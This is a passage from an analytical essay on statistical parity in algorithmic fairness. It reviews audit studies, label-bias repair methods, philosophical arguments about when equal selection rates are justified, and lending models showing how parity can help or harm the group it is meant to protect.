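Pooling can also hide differences. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined seven stages of a hiring system run by Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but this hid substantial disparities.

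### What audit studies can show

In an audit study, researchers send decision-makers matched applicants who differ only in the protected attribute, or in something that signals it. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers pairs of fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Résumés with White-sounding names such as Emily and Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal, the same advantage as eight extra years of experience. *Testing discrimination in practice* cites a 2016 survey of 30 such studies in 15 countries, which found pervasive discrimination against racial and ethnic minorities, but cautions that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

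Audit tests show whether group membership affects the decision, not whether it predicts the target. An employer may be prejudiced, or may believe that one group performs better than another even among people with the same résumé. Economists call acting on such a belief statistical discrimination. Either can produce the same gap in callbacks, and the audit cannot show whether the employer's belief is true.

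A 2015 audit found that American faculty preferred women to equally qualified men by two to one for tenure-track science posts. They may have thought that a woman with the same record must be more able because she had faced more discrimination. If they did and were right, sex predicted ability among people with identical records. The audit cannot settle this, but audits are good evidence about labels, because if employers treat identical applicants differently, their hiring records are a poor guide to applicants' ability.

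Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, used data from an audit to test a common remedy for biased labels. For the audit, researchers had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Because the résumés described people of comparable skill and experience, Sariola and colleagues treated the whole gap as label bias.

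They trained programs to imitate the employers. As a remedy, they deleted older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. This equalises callback rates in the training labels rather than the programs' selection rates, so it is related to demographic parity but not the same. They then compared the two age groups' false positive rates.

When Sariola and colleagues judged the first program, a random forest, against the employers' actual callbacks, its false positive rate was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so it seemed to have overcorrected in their favor. They then repaired the test labels by estimating how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback and switching labels until the groups' callback rates were equal. Against the repaired labels, the random forest's false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for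 younger applicants. For a neural network the gap was 9.5 points, which is the disparity of about 10% that they say ordinary measures missed. When they repaired the training labels as well, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points.

Unrepresentative data made ordinary measures even more misleading. Sariola and colleagues altered the sample so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The neural network then seemed to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels, but favoured younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

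The exact figures call for some caution because the repair was meant to change labels where age had been decisive, but the published procedure changes the rejections of older applicants for whom the estimated effect of age was smallest. This may be an error in the write-up. More fundamentally, the applicants were fictional, so nobody could observe how well they would have worked. The repaired labels are equal because the researchers made them equal. The study is good evidence that biased labels bias a fairness check that relies on them, but no evidence that older and younger people perform equally well.

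### Blind ratings, outcome tests and natural experiments

To measure performance itself, the firm needs a method that doesn't depend on anyone who knows the worker's group, such as anonymous marking of work samples. It could randomly assign each sample to a rater who knows the group or one who doesn't. If a gap between groups shrinks when raters are blind, knowledge of the group was probably affecting the ratings. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a similar experiment in academic journals, where some reviewers know the authors' identities and others don't. Such experiments use real people and real work, so they avoid the question of what it would mean to change someone's race.

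But blind ratings remove only the raters' bias. A saleswoman may have lower sales because customers are prejudiced or because her manager gave her a worse territory, and even an objective count of her sales would reflect either effect.

An outcome test compares how people perform after a decision-maker has selected them. Better performance by one group counts as evidence that the group faced a higher bar. The known flaw is again infra-marginality. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of default is at most 10%. Every male borrower has an 8% chance, while half of the female borrowers have an 8% chance and half have a 2% chance. Women then default 5% of the time and men 8%, so the test would wrongly suggest that the bank set a higher bar for women.

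A more sophisticated method, the threshold test, tries to estimate the bar for approval, but it relies on a statistical model of how applicants' features, groups and outcomes relate. If the bank shares its scores, an outsider can more simply compare default rates between groups among borrowers with the same score. Equal rates at every score would be good evidence that the attribute adds no information to the score, at least for people who received loans. This comparison still depends on accurate labels.

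Natural experiments use events outside the researchers' control to separate causes. One study found that judges in Louisiana's juvenile courts imposed sentences 7% longer in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. The effect came entirely from judges who had studied at the university and was larger for Black defendants. This is evidence that sentence length is a poor label for the seriousness of an offence.

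Apparent natural experiments can be misleading, however. A study of parole hearings found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero as the judges' food breaks approached. Other researchers later found that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to lose, came last in each session.

Cut-offs can provide better evidence. If a bank charges more to everyone who scores below 600, it can compare the default rates of people just above and just below that score. These people should be very similar apart from the price they pay, so the bank can estimate how many defaults the higher price causes.

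### When parity makes decisions more accurate

If the true base rates are equal and the labels are biased, parity can correct the bias. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the good ones are the 500 who hold a certificate. Managers rate group 0 correctly but rate 300 of the 500 good workers in group 1 as poor. A program that learns from these ratings will reject everyone in group 1, because even the certificate holders in that group usually have poor ratings. If parity is required, the program best matches the ratings by selecting the certificate holders in both groups.

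| | Errors against the ratings | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 200 of 2,000 | 500 of 2,000 |
| Parity | 300 of 2,000 | 0 |

Parity lowers the actual error rate from 25% to zero, though it seems to raise it from 10% to 15% when errors are measured against the ratings.

Blum and Stangl studied such cases in general. They assumed that the most accurate rule selects the same share of each group and errs at random with the same probability η in each. These assumptions imply equal base rates. They also assumed unlimited data and bias that affects only the disadvantaged group, a share r of the population. In one kind of bias, some of the group's good members are missing from the data. In another, each good member has a probability ν of receiving a bad label. They asked which fairness constraints would lead a program trained on the biased data to the most accurate rule for the real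 population.

| Method | Good people missing | Good people mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes, but Blum and Stangl say no | No |

For the fairness constraints, "yes" also depends on r, η and the amount of bias. Equal opportunity works because removing or mislabelling good people at random leaves the best rule's true positive rate unchanged. It finds the best rule however severe the bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population, η is below a third, and some correctly labelled good people remain. Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because the 300 underrated workers in the example count as false positives, and group 0 has none.

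Enforcing parity fails when good people are missing from the data. Suppose half of the 500 good people in group 1 are missing, leaving 250 good and 500 poor. The best rule selects only the good people, a third of those who remain, but parity requires half, so the program also selects 125 of the poor ones. When the firm applies this rule to a real group of 1,000, it selects 625 people from group 1, including 125 poor ones, compared with 500 from group 0, so it achieves neither accuracy nor parity.

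Blum and Stangl say that parity also fails when good people are mislabelled, but the certificate example shows that it can succeed. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give exact conditions. With mislabelling alone, the conditions reduce to

1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η).

Equal opportunity succeeds under exactly the same condition. In the example, η = 0, r = 1/2 and ν = 0.6, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.6. (Sharma and Deshpande's theorem also covers missing people, but there it seems to conflict with Blum and Stangl's counterexample, which is easy to check by hand.)

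Reweighting gives more weight to positive records from the disadvantaged group until the groups have the same rate of positive labels. Jiang and Nachum (2020) proved in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that this can correct certain kinds of label bias. But it can fail when two biases cancel out. Suppose a group has 100 good people and 300 poor ones. If 200 of the poor ones are missing from the data and 50 of the good ones are labeled poor, 50 of the remaining 200 records are positive. That rate equals the true base rate of 25%, so there is nothing to reweight. Yet half of the good people are labeled poor, and rejecting the whole group would produce no more errors against the labels than using the best rule.

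Sharma and Deshpande extended the results for equal opportunity to less regular patterns of error, and to programs that can decline to decide difficult cases. They also found that recovery can become impossible when the same bias acts on the data repeatedly. They acknowledge that such simple models cannot accurately represent the historical and social causes of bias.

### Who should have to provide the evidence?

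Blum and Stangl's results assume equal base rates, so they cannot show that base rates are equal. In the certificate example, the firm sees only that 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have good ratings. If the ratings are accurate, the certificate is simply a worse guide for group 1, and parity raises the number of true errors from 200 to 300. If the ratings are biased in the way described, parity lowers it from 500 to zero. When these are the only two possibilities and all errors are equally bad, parity is the better choice if the probability of bias is greater than

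100 / (100 + 500) = 1/6.

The firm doesn't need strong evidence of irrelevance here, since it should impose parity even if it thinks the ratings are probably accurate. If parity would instead add 500 errors when the attribute is relevant and remove only 100 when it is irrelevant, the probability of irrelevance would have to exceed five in six. How much evidence the firm needs therefore depends on how much it would lose by being wrong in each direction.

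People who want evidence before parity is imposed can point out that anyone can suspect a label of bias. Suspicion alone does not establish the direction or size of the bias, and some applicants lose places when parity is imposed. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* recommends examining base rates first. Parity can also do harm where there is little to correct. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a tool that sets different thresholds for different groups. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of 14 cases where selection rates initially differed by more than 20 points, but increased it in three of the four cases where they differed by less than 5. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to assume that a fairness constraint is harmless when groups are already nearly equal.

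The opposing argument is that this evidence is almost never available. A convincing test might require 1,800 people from each group, hired at random and rated blind, and few employers could arrange that. If parity has to wait for such a test, unequal selection continues by default, however biased the labels are. Applicants cannot run the test because the firm controls the records. Sometimes even the organisation using a system lacks the information. *Applied and Filtered* found that Barcelona Activa did not have key details of how its supplier's software matched candidates to jobs or how the supplier had evaluated it.

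This second argument is a persuasive reason for the firm to collect the evidence. A firm can introduce blind ratings or offer a few trial jobs at random far more easily than a rejected applicant can prove that its managers are unfair. If it refuses, its labels deserve less trust. But the argument does not justify presuming that base rates are equal everywhere. A one-in-six chance of serious bias is plausible where the labels come from managers' opinions and audits have found discrimination in similar firms. It is much less plausible where the outcome is objective and the records cover everyone, including the people whom the rule would have rejected.

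## Can parity be justified when the attribute is relevant?

Suppose the firm has accurate labels and records that cover everyone, and they show that 60% of group 0 would do the job well, compared with 40% of group 1. The attribute is then relevant, so the irrelevance condition forbids parity, which it permits *only* when the attribute is irrelevant. "Only" is the most contentious word in the condition. Few people object to parity when two groups are equally able and the labels are biased. It is harder to decide whether a firm that knows the groups differ may still hire 500 people from each.

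### Two assumptions about equality

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about (the construct space) from the measurements it has (the observed space) and the decisions it makes (the decision space). A college might care about grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but see only answers to a questionnaire. An employer might care how well applicants know the job but see only their years of experience.

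Nobody can observe the construct space, so a decision-maker has to assume something about it. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people differ by almost the same amount in the measurements as in the relevant qualities. A college that assumes this believes that some combination of grades and test scores correctly compares applicants' ability. Another assumption, "we're all equal", is that the relevant qualities have almost the same distribution in every group. A large gap between groups in the measurements must then come from how the qualities are measured. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that some verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students.

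They define a process as discriminatory if it distorts the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. They proved that parity prevents this if "we're all equal" is true. The groups are then at most a small distance ε apart in the qualities that matter, and parity keeps them at most a small distance ε′ apart in the decisions. The distance between them therefore changes by at most the larger of ε and ε′.

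If the groups really differ in the relevant attribute, enforcing parity is itself discriminatory. Suppose two groups differ by 20 points in average ability, but a biased test shows a 30-point difference. The test overstates the difference by 10 points. Enforcing parity treats the difference as zero, which understates it by 20 points, and some members of the more able group receive worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

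This supports the irrelevance condition, but Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to mean that the groups differ and the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school. For example, a college that wants to be a social equaliser might admit applicants from different class backgrounds at about the same rate. They use one assumption for both meanings because the mathematics is the same.

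The justifications differ, though. Base rates of 60% and 40% would refute the factual claim that two groups are equally able, but someone who accepts those rates can still make the moral proposal to treat the groups as equally able. Under the irrelevance condition, the factual claim can justify parity but the moral proposal can't. Putting both under one assumption hides the disagreement over whether parity is justified only when the attribute is irrelevant.

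### Amplifying a disparity

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, make the best case for "only". They say that a rule amplifies a disparity if the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in true base rates:

|P(D=1 | A=0) − P(D=1 | A=1)| > |P(Y=1 | A=0) − P(Y=1 | A=1)|.

A firm that hires 700 people from group 0 and 300 from group 1 amplifies the disparity, because it widens a 20-point gap to 40 points. The perfect predictor hires 600 and 400, which keeps the gap at 20 points.

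Yeom and Tschantz think that a good test for discrimination should rule out amplification and still allow a perfect predictor. When base rates are equal, parity does both. It is also the only way to avoid amplification, since any gap in predictions would be larger than the gap in base rates, which is zero. When base rates differ, parity still rules out amplification but forbids the perfect predictor. This limits the firm's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, to 90%, as Zhao and Gordon's bound also implies. If the labels are accurate, equalized odds rules out amplification and still allows the perfect predictor.

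On this account, a gap in decisions needs a justification, and an equally large gap in the target provides one. The argument is persuasive as long as the firm wants only to identify good workers without exaggerating group differences, but Yeom and Tschantz don't claim that these are the only legitimate aims. They allow that it may be fair to amplify a disparity that benefits an oppressed group to correct historical wrongs. They also point out that some aims, such as adequate representation of a group, do not correspond to any quality of an individual. Their definition also doesn't depend on the direction of a gap, so a firm that hired 400 people from group 0 and 600 from group 1 would have a 20-point gap and would not count as amplifying the disparity.

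Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions is often true, so they also consider data with a chosen degree of bias. If the firm's labels show a 20-point gap and the firm attributes half of it to bias, it can defend a hiring gap of at most 10 points.

### Potential and ability

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) separates the factual and moral versions of "we're all equal" by adding innate potential as a stage before ability. Over people's lives, some of this potential becomes realised ability, which an employer then measures. Two groups can have the same potential but different abilities.

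Bias can enter at either step. Measurement bias makes equally able groups look different. "Life's bias" makes groups with the same potential differ in ability, through schools, family income or connections. Hertweck and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women have worse records of repaying loans than men. Lenders may have been more willing to let men pay late, which would be measurement bias. Or more women than men may be single parents, who find repayment harder, which would be life's bias.

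The argument for treating the two alike depends on responsibility. A woman is not responsible for lenders' leniency towards men, or for social arrangements that leave more women than men raising children alone. If it is unfair for the leniency to disadvantage her, it seems unfair for the arrangements to disadvantage her too.

However, not every cause of differences in people's abilities is unjust. People make choices, and some philosophers think parents do no injustice by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this raises the children's IQ and is more common in some cultures than in others. Luck egalitarians, who consider inequalities unjust when people are not responsible for them, would disagree. Hertweck and colleagues doubt that free choice could explain much of a gap between groups with equal potential, since something must have caused the groups to choose differently. But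 they conclude that whether a gap calls for parity depends on both the facts and one's theory of justice.

This leads them to consider the following rule. A decision-maker should impose parity if and only if

- the groups have equal potential, and
- there is measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias.

The rule contradicts the irrelevance condition. In one example, two groups have the same potential to become good salespeople, but one is poorer, so more of its members take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships. As a result, the poorer group ends up less able at sales. The attribute now predicts the target, but the rule still requires parity.

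As stated, the rule is too blunt. Suppose the groups have equal potential and the firm's labels show a 20-point gap, of which 18 points come from choices that everyone considers fair and two from biased ratings. The rule requires the firm to close the whole gap, although only two points are objectionable. A more careful version would require the firm to close only the part that comes from bias or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule for a different reason. They think parity can be wrong when the rule requires it and right when the rule forbids it, and they give an example of each.

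### A therapy before birth

Suppose every fetus starts with the same risk of a disorder that causes great pain and an early death. Employers discriminate against the green group, so more of its members are poor and live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. The groups therefore differ because of injustice, despite having equal potential. Doctors have a test that identifies affected fetuses perfectly and a therapy that cures the disorder before birth but causes a migraine about once a month.

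Suppose the disorder affects 30 of 1,000 green fetuses and 10 of 1,000 orange ones. Treating exactly those 40 violates parity, because doctors select 3% of one group and 1% of the other. To reach parity, they could treat 20 in each group. Ten green children would then have the disorder, and ten healthy orange children would have migraines from a treatment they didn't need.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that nobody has a claim against the perfect test, because every affected child is better off with the therapy and every healthy child is better off without it. Any departure from the test makes someone worse off and nobody better off. This argument is stronger than the usual one, that parity lowers total welfare, because it doesn't require anyone to accept a loss for the sake of others.

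The example is a successful counterexample to the rule. It would largely hold even with a less reliable test, since each family would still want doctors to go by their own child's risk. But it depends on there being enough of the therapy for everyone who needs it, and on people wanting the correct decision. Neither condition holds for the firm, which has 1,000 jobs for 2,000 applicants, and most of those who would do the job badly still want it. Someone loses under any hiring rule, so the firm cannot say that nobody has a claim against the perfect predictor.

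Hertweck and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that many goods can harm the people who receive them, such as a place at a university that is too demanding, or parole for someone who will reoffend and return to prison with a worse record. A loan can also harm a borrower who cannot repay it. Parity is hard to defend in such cases when the attribute is relevant, even if injustice made it so. The diabetes screening described earlier is another example.

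### Rescue drones

In their other example, a system sends drones to rescue people after a flood. Most of the orange group live in a crowded city and most of the green group live in thinly populated suburbs. A flight to the city is much more likely to save someone, so a system that maximises the number of lives saved sends most drones there. Orange people are then perhaps ten times as likely to survive as green people.

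Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for parity here because everyone needs rescue equally, and nobody deserves a lower chance of survival for living in a suburb. Yet the groups may live apart without any background injustice, simply because each has a mild preference for neighbours of its own kind, which can produce segregation over time.

They concede that this example is less robust than the therapy example. Saving more lives is also a moral reason, and they conclude that the best system would compromise between parity and the number of lives saved.

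There may be a further problem. Suppose the flood strands 1,000 people from each group, with 900 orange and 100 green people in the city and the reverse in the suburbs. The rescuers can make 200 flights, each for one person. A flight succeeds 80% of the time in the city and 20% in the suburbs.

| Plan | Orange people saved | Green people saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flights to the city, with residents chosen at random | 144 | 16 | 160 |
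| Same chance of survival for everyone, wherever they live | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| All flights to the city, half of them for each group | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Giving everyone the same chance of survival saves 96 fewer people. The groups can be equalised without saving fewer people by sending every flight to the city and reserving half of them for the green people who live there. This satisfies parity in both flights and lives saved. But it leaves everyone in the suburbs to drown, including the 900 green people whose treatment seemed unfair in the first place.

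So the example supports equal chances for *individuals* with equal claims. Equal rates for the two groups would be a by-product, and a rescuer who aims at equal rates can fail to give individuals equal chances. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a bad one once people target it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) examines more generally when a fairness measure remains valuable as a constraint.

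### Equal claims outside emergencies

Defenders of parity sometimes extend the idea of equal claims to ordinary goods. Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, imagine a parent with one toy and two children who have behaved about equally well. It seems fairer to let them take turns than to give the toy to the one who behaved slightly better. They use this example to distinguish predicting an outcome from deciding who gets what, since even a perfect prediction of who will repay a loan doesn't determine who ought to receive one.

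That distinction is sound, but the toy example does not fully justify parity. A firm might decide that everyone who would do the job well has an equal claim to it. If it had only 500 jobs, it could hold a lottery among the 600 good applicants from group 0 and the 400 from group 1, hiring about 300 and 200. The lottery gives qualified people the same chance in each group, which is equal opportunity. To justify parity by equal claims, the firm would have to say that people who would do the job badly have as strong a claim to it as people who would do it well. Equal claims regardless of ability are plausible for rescue from a flood, but not for most jobs.

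Career advice is a better case for parity. Foulds and Pan describe a system, trained on social media data, that tended to recommend computer science and executive positions to boys and homemaking, nursing and customer service to girls. If its predictions were accurate because women and men enter these occupations at different rates, sex would be relevant to the target. But recommending computer science to a girl takes nothing from a boy, and the system's purpose is to widen people's choices. A correction based on parity reduced the stereotyping. The irrelevance condition would rule out this correction if the predictions were accurate, which is a reason to doubt that parity is justified only when the attribute is irrelevant.

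### When representation is the aim

Some organisations want a particular mix of people. Foulds and Pan argue that members of marginalised groups can notice problems that a dominant group overlooks, and that diversity may improve creativity and problem-solving. If a police force works better when it resembles the city's population, an applicant's group is relevant to what the force needs, although it is not part of their ability to do the job. The force can then have a reason to equalise selection rates across groups even when individual ability differs.

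But representation and parity can require different numbers. Suppose a city has two groups of equal size, and its force has 200 places for 1,500 applicants from group 0 and 500 from group 1. Parity selects 10% of the applicants from each group, which is 150 from group 0 and 50 from group 1. Matching the city's mix would mean selecting 100 from each, at rates of 6.7% and 20%. Representation therefore supports parity only if the applicants have the same mix as the population the organisation wants to resemble.

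Reparation for past wrongs raises a similar difficulty, because equal selection rates may not be the right amount of compensation. Foulds and Pan cite US President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 metaphor of a race in which one of two runners has had shackled legs and is forty yards behind. Removing the shackles halfway through does not make the race fair. Critics of affirmative action ask about runners who carried lighter burdens and are ten or twenty yards behind, such as the children of poor white families. Parity between racial groups does not compensate these people, and they may lose places because of it.

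### When nobody can measure the target

A firm may also lack a trustworthy label, so it cannot tell whether the attribute is relevant. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend parity in this situation. Their example is predicting reoffending from arrests when police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely. Without information to quantify any real difference between the groups, they favour treating the groups as equally likely to reoffend.

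The irrelevance condition gives the opposite answer, since nobody has strong evidence of irrelevance either.

Foulds and Pan argue for parity when it is unclear whether a gap is fair. Removing a fair gap harms the advantaged group, which usually has more resources to bear the harm, whereas leaving an unfair gap harms the disadvantaged group. They conclude that, other things being equal, parity minimises expected harm if the gap is at least 50% likely to be unfair.

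Their premises actually support a lower threshold. If a given loss is w times as bad for the disadvantaged group, parity does less expected harm whenever the probability of unfairness is greater than

1 / (1 + w).

With w = 2, the threshold is one in three. But the premise about resources concerns group averages. The people who lose jobs under parity are those in the advantaged group who only just qualified, and they may be no richer than the people who replace them. For them w could be close to 1, which would bring the threshold back to about 50%. Foulds and Pan also limit the argument to cases where parity reduces accuracy only slightly and nobody has reason to think the gap is legitimate. Within those limits, the argument is a reasonable way to choose under ignorance, but it does not help a firm that knows its base rates are 60% and 40%.

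### Conditional parity as a compromise

Conditional parity is a compromise that allows a gap in selection rates when legitimate characteristics explain it. Foulds and Pan recommend it when other known factors (confounders) account for a gap, such as the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case.

As before, the difficulty is deciding which characteristics are legitimate. In the earlier wiring example, conditional parity left a 24-point gap because more applicants from group 0 held an electrician's certificate. If group 1 has fewer certificates because its schools were worse, that injustice produced the whole gap.

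One response is to refuse to condition on anything that injustice has influenced. This would exclude almost everything, including most skills. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) proposes a narrower test, based on whether a piece of evidence would still indicate the outcome in a similar world without the relevant injustice.

They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from past crime records. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to detect crimes as they happen. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods. The records fail the test if crime clusters in those neighbourhoods because of segregation and a lack of investment, since without these the location of past crimes would do little to predict future ones. Camera footage passes, because a camera would still record a crime in a just society. Past records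 of theft at a busy railway station pass too, because crowds attract pickpockets anywhere.

Their medical examples show more clearly how the test could guide conditional parity, which they do not discuss. Suppose a hospital has to ration a drug and wants to give it to the patients who will benefit most.

| What predicts a poor result | Why it does | Would it still do so without the injustice? |
|---|---|---|
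| A genetic variant | The body processes the drug differently | Yes |
| Type 2 diabetes, commoner in one group partly because of injustice | The drug works less well in people with diabetes | Yes |
| Low income or unstable housing | Patients miss appointments or cannot store the drug | No |

A hospital that followed the test could condition on the variant and on diabetes, but would avoid conditioning on income. It could instead help poor patients with transport or housing, so that the drug worked as well for them as for others. Similar help at the point of treatment would not make the drug work better in someone with diabetes.

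The test is much more permissive than the rule about unjust life's bias, although Michele Loi is an author of both papers. It depends only on the link between the evidence and the outcome, not on why one group has more of the evidence. An electrician's certificate passes because it would indicate skill in any society, so the firm may condition on it even if bad schools explain the 24-point gap. This is a sensible place to draw the line for someone who wants competent electricians, but it will not satisfy a defender of parity who cares about potential.

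Loi and colleagues admit that judgements about a world without injustice are uncertain, and require only reasonable confidence. Failing the test is a reason for caution when the decision imposes a burden, but it does not rule the decision out. When the decision provides support, failing the test is an additional reason to act. If injustice has given a minority group a higher risk of diabetes, that strengthens the case for offering its members more places on a prevention programme. Injustice is a reason to select the groups at different rates in this case, as it was for the therapy before birth.

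### Advice for practitioners

Published guidance mostly does not follow the irrelevance condition. Makhlouf and colleagues provide a decision diagram for choosing a criterion based on the features of a case. They recommend parity where a law or an organisation's policy sets a standard of equality, or where people suspect historical or measurement bias. They advise against parity where the true outcome is available. Foulds and Pan give a twelve-point checklist that begins with who might be harmed and whether a gap has fair or unfair causes.

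| Situation | Irrelevance condition | Makhlouf and colleagues | Foulds and Pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence of equal base rates, biased labels | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Untrustworthy labels, base rates unknown | No parity | Parity | Parity, if there is reason to suspect unfairness and little accuracy is at stake |
| Accurate labels, gap caused by injustice | No parity | Conflicting advice | Parity is a good candidate |
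| Accurate labels, gap with legitimate causes | No parity | No parity | No parity |

The advice conflicts because Makhlouf and colleagues count an accurate record of an unequal world as historical bias. They mention data in which only 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives are women. In the diagram, suspected historical bias favours parity, but the availability of the true outcome counts against it. Anyone using the diagram with an accurate record of injustice therefore has to decide the moral question themselves.

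Foulds and Pan answer that question more directly, since they include bias in society among the reasons for parity. They also vary the strength of the remedy with the evidence. Where high accuracy is important, they generally recommend the fairest model whose accuracy is at least 95% of the ordinary model's. For a firm with a perfect predictor, this means hiring 550 people from group 0 and 450 from group 1. They reserve strict parity, with a substantial loss of accuracy, for cases with strong evidence that most of the gap has unfair causes.

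This standard is as demanding as the irrelevance condition but requires different evidence. The firm would have to show why only 40% of group 1 would do the job well, and persuade others that the reason is unjust. Foulds and Pan expect people to disagree about this along political lines, with the left more inclined to see unfair causes and the right legitimate ones.

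## How can parity harm the people it is meant to help?

Even if the firm can trace its 60% and 40% base rates to injustice, it still has to ask whether parity would help group 1. Some people are worse off for being selected, as with the therapy before birth, so a group doesn't always gain when its selection rate rises. People who argue for parity usually assume that it does, because they treat selection as a benefit. Parity also doesn't determine which members of a group are selected, and a firm can satisfy it by selecting fewer people from the other group.

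### Loans that borrowers cannot repay

A loan helps a borrower who repays it and hurts one who defaults. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this to find out when parity in lending would lower the credit scores of the group it is supposed to protect. In their model, a borrower who repays gains some points and a borrower who defaults loses some. If ρ is the chance of repaying, the expected change in a borrower's score is

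ρ × gain − (1 − ρ) × penalty.

In their simulation, repaying a loan raised a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two in three.

The outcome curve plots the change in a group's average score against its selection rate, assuming the bank lends to the people with the highest scores first. The curve rises at first, because the earliest borrowers are likely to repay. It peaks when the next borrower has a two in three chance of repaying, then falls, and may drop below zero. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the group's average score "active harm". They use "relative harm" when the group does worse than it would if the bank maximised its profit.

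Suppose group 1 consists of five equal-sized bands of people, each with a different chance of repaying. People who get no loan keep the same score.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change per borrower | Selection rate if the bank lends to this band and those above | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 75% | +18.8 | 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | −15.0 | 60% | +11.3 |
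| 45% | −48.8 | 80% | +1.5 |
| 30% | −82.5 | 100% | −15.0 |

A bank that gains $1 on each repaid loan and loses $4 on each default breaks even on a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying. It therefore lends only to the top band, which is 20% of the group, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Lending to 40% of the group would raise the average more, as would any rate between 20% and about 62%. But if parity required the bank to lend to more than about 82% of the group, the average score would fall.

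Liu and colleagues assume that banks are generally more cautious than borrowers' interests require, because a default costs the bank the amount it lent, while a repaid loan earns it only the interest. Under this assumption, they prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes active harm.

How far parity raises lending to group 1 depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Suppose 90% of group 0 have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. Without parity, the bank would lend to 90% of group 0. With parity, it has to lend to the same share of each group, and it raises that share as long as its profit on the next borrowers from group 0 exceeds its loss on the next borrowers from group 1. When group 1 is small, few of those borrowers come from it, so the bank can gain from raising the share even if it loses heavily on each of them.

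| Group 1's share of the population | Selection rate under parity | Change in group 1's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | +14.3 |
| 35% | 60% | +11.3 |
| 25% | 80% | +1.5 |
| 18% | 90% | −6.8 |

So the same constraint can be best for group 1 or cause it active harm. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that if the bank would choose a selection rate for the larger group that is high enough to cause active harm in the smaller one, parity causes active harm whenever the smaller group's share of the population is low enough.

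They then ran the model on the US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, parity led it to lend so much that the average score of Black borrowers fell. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that parity did not lower their average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation caused no active harm in either case.

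The simulation probably overstates the danger because, like Hardt and colleagues' estimate of lost profit, it counts default on any account, which is much more common than default on a particular new loan. It also assumes that repaying raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan affects more than a credit score, and these numbers might greatly understate the benefit of buying a car and getting a better job, or the harm of losing a house.

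Liu and colleagues found settings in which equal opportunity causes harm and parity brings an improvement. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximising profit. This happens when a profit-maximising bank would already lend to a larger share of the people who would repay in that group than in the other. Parity never has this effect if the bank would otherwise select the disadvantaged group at a lower rate.

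### When the bank underestimates the group

In the cases so far, the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also proved that a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores will lend to fewer of its members than if it scored them accurately, with or without parity. Parity is then less likely to raise lending so far that it harms the group, and the group has more to gain from it.

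Suppose group 1 is 25% of the population and the bank underestimates each member's chance of repaying by 15 percentage points. Without parity, it now lends to nobody in group 1, because even the top band seems to have only a 75% chance of repaying. With parity, it lends to 60% of the group instead of 80%.

| | Without parity | With parity |
|---|---|---|
| Bank estimates accurately | +10.5 | +1.5 |
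| Bank underestimates group 1 | 0 | +11.3 |

Parity is a large improvement when the bank is biased, although it caused relative harm when the bank was accurate. This fits the irrelevance condition, but bias does not guarantee that parity is safe. If group 1 were 18% of the population, the bank would still lend to 90% of the group and the average score would still fall.

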